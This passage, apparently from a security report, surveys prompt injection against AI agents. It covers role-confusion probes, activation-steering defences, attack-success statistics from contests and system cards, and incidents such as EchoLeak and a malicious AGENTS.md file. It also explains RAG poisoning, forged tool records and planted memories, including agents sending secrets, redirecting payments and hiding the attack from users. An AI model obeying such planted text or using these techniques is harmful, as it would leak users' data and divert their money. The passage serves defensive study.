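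Ye and colleagues investigated whether an attacker needs the special tokens, since a model might also treat text as the user's because the text sounds like something a user would write. They built role probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors to estimate which role the model associates with each token.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model. They made five copies of every passage and labelled one each as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. Because the words were identical, the probe could tell the copies apart only by the effect of the label. In real conversations, users ask questions and tools return records, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise questions and records without learning anything about labels.

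For a token with internal vector h, the probe computes a probability for each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ), summed over all roles s

Training the probe sets the numbers w and b and leaves the language model's weights fixed. Ye and colleagues define a token's "Userness" as the probability of the user role and its "Toolness" as the probability of the tool role.

The probes also worked on real conversations, which were not in their training data. In a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, the user's messages had an average Userness of 74%, and 75% after Ye and colleagues removed every role label. The style of the messages had moved the model's vectors in the same direction as a user label would.

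### User-style text with a tool label

When a web page contains a command written as if by the user, the command's style conflicts with its label. To reproduce this conflict, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations containing messages from real people and labelled all the text as tool output. They then measured the user-style text with probes for four open models.

| Model | Userness with a user label | Userness with a tool label | Toolness with a tool label |
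|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Labelling the text "tool" lowered Userness by no more than about 12 percentage points, whereas it would have dropped to nearly zero if the label determined how the models represented the text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, in which text that imitates a role acquires that role's authority. They also found that models can mistake fabricated reasoning in a message or web page for their own and act on its conclusions.

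Position has a similar effect on system text. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability of the system role was about 5% for this prompt but close to 100% for unlabelled text at the very beginning. This may help explain why moving an instruction between the system and user roles often changes so little.

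A probe measures only part of what a model's vectors contain, though. Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier specifically to separate instructions from data, and it did so reliably after several layers, even in an unrotated Llama 3.1 8B. The models that Ye and colleagues studied may also retain a trace of the true label that has too little influence on their behaviour.

### Role confusion and attack success

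Ye and colleagues then tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks. They wrote one command telling an agent to find a file of secrets and upload it to an outside server, and put the same command in 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain words that the text came from the user or from a tool. Others imitated the message format of another company's model, and some gave no indication of a role.

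In each of 1,000 attempts, they hid a framed command in a Wikipedia article and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. They measured Userness over the command alone. The command was always the same, so differences in Userness had to come from the text around it. They then grouped the attempts by Userness. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% of those in the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between.

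Frames that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. These frames might simply persuade the model, with high Userness as a side effect. To test this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included both Userness and the role each frame claimed. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. Among frames that claim the same role, an increase of 0.1 in Userness, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

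This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to injection in gpt-oss-20b, but all 1,000 attempts used that one model and one command. Russinovich applied a similar measure to other attacks and got mixed results. In gpt-oss-20b, successful injections again had higher Userness than failed ones, although the injected text usually looked more like tool output than the genuine record next to it did. In Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success. Changing activations along the line between "user" and "tool" affected how often injections were followed in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen3-30B.

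Qwen3-30B is also one of the models in which Ye and colleagues found high Userness for text labelled as tool output. A model can therefore represent a stranger's text as user text without that representation determining whether it obeys the text. The claim that attackers can imitate a principal has fairly broad support, but role confusion may not be the main reason injection works in every model.

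### Steering activations away from obedience

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, targets obedience more directly. He collected pairs of cases that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, and calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors in the two groups. This gives a direction d of length one. While the model reads its context, the software subtracts a fixed amount s of this direction from the vector h of every token in a tool result, then restores the vector's original length:

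h′ = |h| × (h − s·d) / |h − s·d|

If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and s is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4). Rescaling this to the original vector's length of 5 gives (0, 5). This removes the part of the vector that pointed towards obedience without changing the weights. The software treats all tool results alike, so it doesn't have to identify suspicious text.

Russinovich checked that a direction affected behaviour before using it. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the share of injections the model followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. Another candidate direction identified attacks very well, but subtracting it made no difference. Developers therefore can't always use a signal that reveals an injection to stop it.

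He tested CounterSteer on five open models of 8 to 106 billion parameters, using 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Attacks succeeded in 10% to 49% of cases without the defence, depending on the model, and in 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The defended models still completed 93% to 100% as many ordinary tasks as before. An adaptive attacker that kept rewriting its injections succeeded about 18% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 19% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67% and 73% without the defence.

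Like ASIDE, CounterSteer uses information that an attacker's text cannot alter, namely the software's record of where each tool result begins and ends. Both results count against the strong version of the structural argument, which says that nothing inside the model could ever help. But CounterSteer needs access to the model's activations and a new direction for each model. It can also make a model worse at reasoning about the documents it reads. When Russinovich put ordinary test questions inside steered text, gpt-oss-20b's score on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points.

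In the main AgentDojo run with gpt-oss-20b, all the attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved material. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to follow the instructions in each invoice, the sender doesn't need to imitate her, because she has already authorised those instructions.

CounterSteer also performed poorly against attacks that change only a detail of the agent's tool call, not its choice of tool. For example, an invoice might include a plain note that the supplier's account number has changed, and the agent could copy the new number into an otherwise genuine payment. Russinovich had 24 wordings to try on each of 18 cases, and for 13 of them he found one that worked. The most effective wordings were bland corrections that made no claim to authority. His probes could not predict from the injected text whether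 the model would adopt the false detail, but they could detect the decision when the model was writing that part of the call. By then, the model had often quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning.

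## How often injected instructions steer agents

Published attack success rates range from 0% to over 90%. At those rates, an accounts assistant that received a thousand invoices, each with a planted line asking for the firm's latest bank statement, would send it anywhere from zero to more than 900 times. Models differ a great deal, but part of this range comes from what the testers chose to count.

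### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. Suppose testers set up ten versions of the accounts assistant's job and try 50 planted lines on each. Five attempts succeed, all in the same two versions. The rate is then 1% per attempt (5 of 500) but 20% per scenario (2 of 10). The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating the risk from one stray email. The rate per scenario is more useful to a firm that expects a persistent attacker, who needs to succeed only once.

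If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each invoice has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (p) and an attacker can send 100 of them (n), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, though. If a model reliably ignores a certain wording, repeating it a hundred times achieves little. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 0.5% per attempt. But a hundred attempts on each scenario will almost certainly succeed in the weak one and fail in the rest, so the average after a hundred attempts is about 10% instead of 39%. Differences in difficulty always lower the average below the formula's answer, but an attacker who learns from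 each failure can raise it again.

The formula can give far too high a success rate for many attempts, as it does for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

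Results also depend on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed test uses the same list of planted texts against every model, which makes models easy to compare, but a developer may have trained its model on similar texts. Adaptive attackers, like those who broke StruQ and SecAlign, revise their text as they go. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that combines known techniques and has 100 attempts in each environment. It still reports a rate per attempt, the percentage of individual attacks that worked.

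Finally, some tests consider whether the user could notice the attack. The bookkeeper can ring the bank if the assistant's closing message mentions that it emailed a bank statement to an outside address, but she may not find out for months if the message mentions only the payment. A test that checks only tool calls would count both attacks as equally successful.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

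The largest public measurement that required concealment comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 distinct attempts on 13 models. Staff of several companies whose models took part co-wrote the paper. The contest website gave each model a random name to stop participants from choosing targets by reputation.

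Each scenario begins partway through an agent's task. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email that the assistant is about to read. The participant tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involve an agent that calls tools, 15 involve a coding agent, and 8 involve an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

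To succeed, an attack normally had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the injection. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the program, so they didn't test concealment, and two used only the judge.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. They could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the 3.2% rate from all attempts, so unsubmitted attacks count as failures. Of the submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded.

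By this measure, the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Across all models, attacks worked most often on tool-calling agents (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

The concealment requirement lowered these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final reply also met the other criteria. Opus 4.5's reply met them in only 24% of the cases where it carried out the action. If the contest had counted actions alone, Gemini's rate would have been nearly twice as high and Opus's about four times as high.

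Opus 4.5 looks less secure when results are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Participants attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the paper's main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Its weaknesses were probably concentrated in a minority of scenarios, although participants may also have concentrated their efforts there.

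### Is 0.5% an upper limit?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text, and they knew the exact action the agent had to take. An attacker sending an invoice would have to guess what tools the accounts assistant has and what instructions its developer gave it.

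But the contest's success rates count every failed attempt by participants of all skill levels, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A real attacker could start with texts that have already worked. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% on Opus 4.5 and reached 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. Gray Swan's figure for Opus 4.5 is higher still, at 4.7%. So the contest's rates are better read as an average over many attackers who had unusually good information.

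The reruns also showed that attacks that break strong models are especially likely to work on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a well-defended model and expect it to work on many weaker ones. However, attacks often failed when rerun on the model they had originally broken, so one success doesn't prove that an attack is reliable.

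One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Among the broader strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified, planting fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This fits the explanation that models mistake planted text for their own or a principal's. However, most of the models had their reasoning mode turned off, and the strategy may work differently when it is on.

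### Capability and robustness

The Arena results give little support to a general rule that more capable models are either safer, because they recognise attacks better, or more dangerous, because they follow planted instructions more competently. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3).

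Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its general capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, as was the more capable of the two Amazon models. The reruns are consistent with the conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, followed the planted text in 16% of cases, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

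### StakeBench

StakeBench, a benchmark of shopping agents introduced in *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher rates. It uses a working imitation of an online shop. A user gives an agent an ordinary shopping task, and an attacker controls text that a reviewer or seller could normally write, such as a product review or description. The attacker may want the agent to buy a different product, disclose personal details, cancel an order or get stuck in a loop.

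Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates and adapted each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran every case three times on four combinations of agent software and model, or 3,168 runs in total. Nine templates changed the user's own request, and these direct attacks succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs. The other 13 templates were indirect injections, which accounted for 1,872 runs and had the following results.

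| Agent software | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one in BrowserUse. The software around the model also affects the risk, so a company can't judge the risk of its product from the model's score alone.

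The attacks aimed at the user, such as those meant to induce an unwanted purchase, succeeded about half the time but disrupted the agent's task in fewer than one in five runs. A shopper who checked only whether the agent had finished the task would often have missed the attack.

### Why StakeBench's rates are so much higher

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between StakeBench's 42% to 69% and the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%, because both studies tested GPT-5. In the Arena, GPT-5 was among the more robust models, which carried out harmful actions in only 1% to 3% of attempts. In StakeBench, planted text succeeded against it in 42% or 53% of runs, depending on the agent software.

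A more likely reason is that the two studies selected their attacks differently. The Arena counted each participant's early and unsuccessful ideas. Wang and colleagues started with a much larger set of templates, tried them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, and discarded many that were unrealistic, redundant or hard to evaluate. Neither was a model they were going to test, but they knew they could run the remaining templates reliably on real agents. When the Arena reran only attacks that had already worked, the rates rose to between 2.5% and 53%, which shows how much selection can matter.

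StakeBench also did not require concealment. An attack counted once the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, even if the agent told the user everything in its final message. The Arena's results for Gemini and Opus show that this difference alone could change a success rate by a factor of two to four.

Many of StakeBench's attack goals were also close to what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this with a template designed to change which product the agent buys. When the attacker's product was in the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. For a product in another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the attacker's goal was something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%. The Arena's harmful actions were also related to the agent's task, but an agent told to choose a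 product has little reason to suspect a recommendation it reads in a review.

StakeBench may understate the danger because agents sometimes failed at the shopping task before they reached the planted text, and the benchmark counts those runs as failed attacks. When Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse directly at the planted text, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 71% to 97%. A more competent agent might therefore get a worse score simply because it reaches the planted text more often.

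GPT-5 judged the runs, and it agreed with human annotators on attack success in about 91% of those they checked. Errors of this size can't explain the gap. It seems that StakeBench measures how agents respond to prepared attacks with plausible goals, while the Arena measures how often a crowd's attempts succeed and stay hidden.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The tests vary, and the developer's own staff run some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes an internal and an external test.

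The internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that was trained through self-play, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In the external test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and tool use. It estimated that attacks on Astra would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, about a third of the 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

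Gray Swan's result is worse than OpenAI's, even allowing for the different units. By the formula for independent attempts, a failure rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts implies an average of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's internal test. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in that test. Gray Swan's attacks came from people, so they are better evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar text.

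Astra's 8.5% equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the original Arena, but the two are not comparable. Gemini's rate is for one attempt by an ordinary participant, while Astra's is for up to 15 attempts using attacks selected because they had worked.

OpenAI's newer models differ in how well they resist injection. OpenAI's October figures for the related GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If Sol and Astra were given the same test, Sol failed almost 14 times as often as Astra on indirect attacks.

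### Results for Claude and other models

Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 also include a Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan later began publishing results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's best and worst injection scores, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports one for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

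| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's results, in Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The same |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | The same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica |
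| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, in Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates of 20.0% and 27.0%. Gray Swan's attacks produced both figures, so the difference probably comes from the set of attacks or the model's settings. The 0.3-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5 is therefore too small to justify ranking them. The gap between either of them and Nemotron is far too large for those factors to explain, and companies that build agents on open models such as Nemotron would need to rely much more on other protections.

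A model's resistance to injection can also vary between products. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

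Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attacks also aren't a random sample, because attackers look for cases that the tests missed.

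Other published figures measure the protections around a model. Meta tested its LlamaFirewall software on the AgentDojo benchmark and found that it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat's comparison of four developers' disclosures. This result helps in judging LlamaFirewall, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed against a Meta model in a particular product.

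All these results will become outdated as attackers improve. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the firm's new contest for attacks on agents offers $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize money in the first Arena.

### Planted text on the web and on users' machines

Tests always expose the agent to an attack, but in ordinary use someone first has to plant the text where an agent will find it. There is good evidence that people do this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

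These findings show that attackers are trying, and what some of them want, but not that any agent paid. To pay, an agent would have to visit the page, obey the hidden text, have access to funds and get past any approval step. Even a complete count of such pages wouldn't show how many attacks succeeded, because a page does no damage if no agent visits it, while a popular page could affect thousands of users.

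TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that a firm called Forever Security found a malicious *AGENTS.md* file in a customer's downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give instructions to coding agents. This one looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for agents to install malware and send away session tokens, which let anyone who has them use a logged-in account. The firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It couldn't establish how the file had arrived but suspected a compromised website.

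Forever Security also reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. This shows that both products could be vulnerable, but it is a separate finding from what happened on the customer's machine. The file is hard for an instruction hierarchy to handle because agents are supposed to follow instructions in files with that name. The agent needs a way to check whether its user, or someone the user trusts, put the file there.

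### Demonstrations against real products

Researchers have shown several times that attacks work on products in everyday use. One of the best-known examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for workplace documents and email. Cross describes it as an indirect injection that could extract data without the user doing anything. The flaw is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-32711, which confirms that it existed but not that a criminal used it. Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before any customers were affected.

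EchoLeak is particularly relevant to the accounts assistant because the attacker needed no cooperation from the victim. Many email attacks depend on someone opening an attachment or clicking a link, and companies train their staff not to. That training doesn't help if software reads the message on the employee's behalf.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents that Google's Gemini assistants would read during ordinary requests. They demonstrated 14 attacks, some of which sent data to an outsider or operated devices in the user's home. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, which is an assessment of risk, not an attack success rate. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

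Such demonstrations have continued with newer agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's browser extension, and one of the methods was to poison an agent's memory. Researchers choose their target, prepare the conditions and publish what works, so these successes show which attacks are possible but can't be used to estimate how often they would succeed.

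### Evidence of harm

The hijacking of the recruitment start-up's Twitter bot in 2022 was public and mostly embarrassing. Harm from an agent with access to private files is harder to confirm. The victim has to notice the loss, preserve the text the agent read and show that it caused the agent's action. An attack that meets the Arena's concealment requirement would make even noticing the loss difficult.

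According to Cross, IBM estimates that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If accurate, this would imply that companies have suffered and investigated a number of such breaches. But the incidents can't be identified from a second-hand average, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the injection and how much from stolen passwords or other failures in the same breach. The attack on the Forever Security customer is much better described, but the firm reports that it prevented the harm.

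## Manipulating an agent with false data, records and memories

An attacker can steal money without changing what the bookkeeper asked the accounts assistant to do, whereas stealing a bank statement requires getting the assistant to do something she never asked for. Suppose the assistant looks up the stationery supplier and reads a forged record that contains the attacker's account number but no instructions. It then prepares a £480 payment for a genuine invoice, dated Friday as she asked, and the money goes to the attacker.

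*SPA* (2026) classes this as an attack on data flow. The agent's plan follows the user's intended steps, but one of the values it uses comes from an attacker. The attack works only if the false value reaches the context and the model uses it over any true one. An attacker can plant the value in a document store the agent searches, disguise it as the output of a trusted tool, or get the agent to save it as a memory.

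### False passages in a retrieval store

Many products answer questions through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever turns the question and every stored passage into vectors. It picks the k passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's and copies them into the context, and the model answers from them. Anyone who can add a passage to the store, such as a wiki editor, a web publisher or an employee of the firm, may therefore be able to change an answer.

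Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants passages that must each meet two conditions. A passage must resemble the question closely enough to be among the k passages retrieved, and it must lead the model to the false answer when it is the only passage in the context. A passage that merely repeats the question would be easy to retrieve but wouldn't mislead the model, so Zou and colleagues wrote a separate piece of text for each condition and joined the two.

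"PoisonedRAG" tested an attack that planted five passages supporting a false answer to each target question among about 2.7 million genuine passages. The attack did not require access to the retriever or the model. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions from one standard set. The tests used models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation.

This is easier than the size of the store suggests, because the model reads only k passages. If k is five and the attacker wrote all five, the context contains no true passage to compare them with. Later researchers limited the attacker to one planted passage per question, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that this can still work. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), that attack's passages describe the correct answer as outdated, so a single passage can discredit the true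 ones beside it. A notice that the stationery supplier has changed banks would discredit the old account number in the same way.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses one document per question. In eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and model, its attack had the highest success rate of those compared. But the tests used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, 100 questions per dataset and only a sample of each document collection, so they give little evidence of how a leading model would do with a full document collection.

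More capable models reject some false passages. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI security agents on 11 hacking puzzles, with false write-ups in their knowledge base. Some of the false claims misled only the less capable generation of models, some misled both generations, and others failed even when the researchers gave them directly to the agent. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the passage and rejected it through its own reasoning. *Architecture Matters* also mentions earlier work in which systems based on Claude were markedly more resistant than others.

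This may not help much with invoices. An agent can test a false claim about a puzzle by trying it, and compare a false claim about a public figure with what the model learned in training. But it can't check a small supplier's bank details unless someone gives it a way to.

A lower attack success rate can also hide new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the same questions with clean and poisoned passages, with and without defences. The defences stopped some attacks but also led to attacker-chosen answers that did not appear without them. The ranking of the defences changed with how answers were judged.

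### Forged records and tool results

A forged record is planted text made to look as if it came from a source the agent trusts. Suppose the small type on the invoice is laid out like an entry in the firm's supplier register, with the supplier's name and the attacker's account number. The program copies it into the context as part of the invoice. If the genuine entry is also in the context, where the payment goes depends on which entry the model treats as the firm's own record.

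Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide tool results into trusted data, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address is trusted and the body is not. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. An injected instruction succeeds when

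model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

and a forged record succeeds when

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The attacker's text affects the output as an instruction would in the first case, and as a trusted record would in the second. Role labels don't help in the second case because T and U both have the tool label, as the register entry and the invoice do. A model that ignored every instruction in tool text could still treat a false record in that text as true.

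Ordinary software prevents this kind of forgery by altering any punctuation in an outsider's text that matches the punctuation between fields. But Choi and colleagues found that language models often treated altered or similar punctuation as real field separators. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on simple questions about structured records. The models returned the forged value in 31% to 43% of cases. On simulated web pages with a fake button, the range was 33% to 100%.

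They then tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 on a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 108 attacks that used forged data and 935 existing attacks that used planted instructions. Without any added defence, 49.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the planted-instruction attacks. No defence allowed more than 0.7% of the planted-instruction attacks to succeed, but most defences were much less effective against forged data.

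| Added defence | How it works | Success of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine field | 28.7% |
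| Progent | Blocks tool calls that break written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Tracks the source of each value | 0% |

AlignmentCheck did little to stop the attacks because the agent's actions matched the request. The bookkeeper had asked it to pay the supplier. CaMeL's strict setting stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

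The gap between the 49.1% success rate for forged data and the 0.2% rate for planted instructions probably exaggerates how much harder forged data is to resist. The planted instructions came from a public benchmark, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 against similar ones, while the forgeries were new. Developers could train models against forgeries too. Some of the successful forgeries led the agent to give the user a wrong answer, not to take a harmful action, so the 49.1% rate doesn't mean that half of forged invoices would redirect a payment.

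Choi and colleagues showed that two of these attacks work on real products, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the command in the comment. In the other, the description of a proposed code change included a fake result of the step in which the agent fetches the code for review. The agent reviewed the harmless code in the description and merged the real, malicious code without reading it.

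By default, all three products ask the user to approve such commands. Choi and colleagues expect many users to approve them, because the agent's on-screen explanation repeats the forgery as fact. They did not measure this, but it is plausible for the accounts assistant. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper that the account number matches the register, she has little reason to check it herself.

Even when an agent accepts forged data, the attacker may not get the intended result. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the text that describes a robot's surroundings, such as an object's location, and left the user's instruction and the model unchanged. The language model often adopted the attacker's goal in its plan, but the robot achieved that goal less often, because it also had to find the object, reach it and be able to move it. An agent making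 a payment faces fewer physical obstacles.

### Planted memories

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "context manipulation" for attacks on any part of what an agent reads. They divide this context into the user's prompts, external data, fixed knowledge and interaction history. An attacker may be able to alter any of these, but the paper focuses mainly on the history.

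Researchers studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Each agent kept one history for all its users across the platforms it ran on. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent an agent a message containing fabricated past exchanges, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency, it sent the funds to the attacker's address. The transfer was on a test network, so nobody lost money.

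On a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks, attacks using planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model tested, while instructions planted in tool results almost never did. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers put the memories directly into the text the agent retrieved, so the attacks didn't have to get the agent to save them. Many of the memories were also instructions, for example to redirect future transfers. The 55.1% figure is therefore better evidence of how far models rely on their own history than of the effect of a plain false fact.

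In a full attack, a memory has to pass three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls writing, retrieval and utilization. The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

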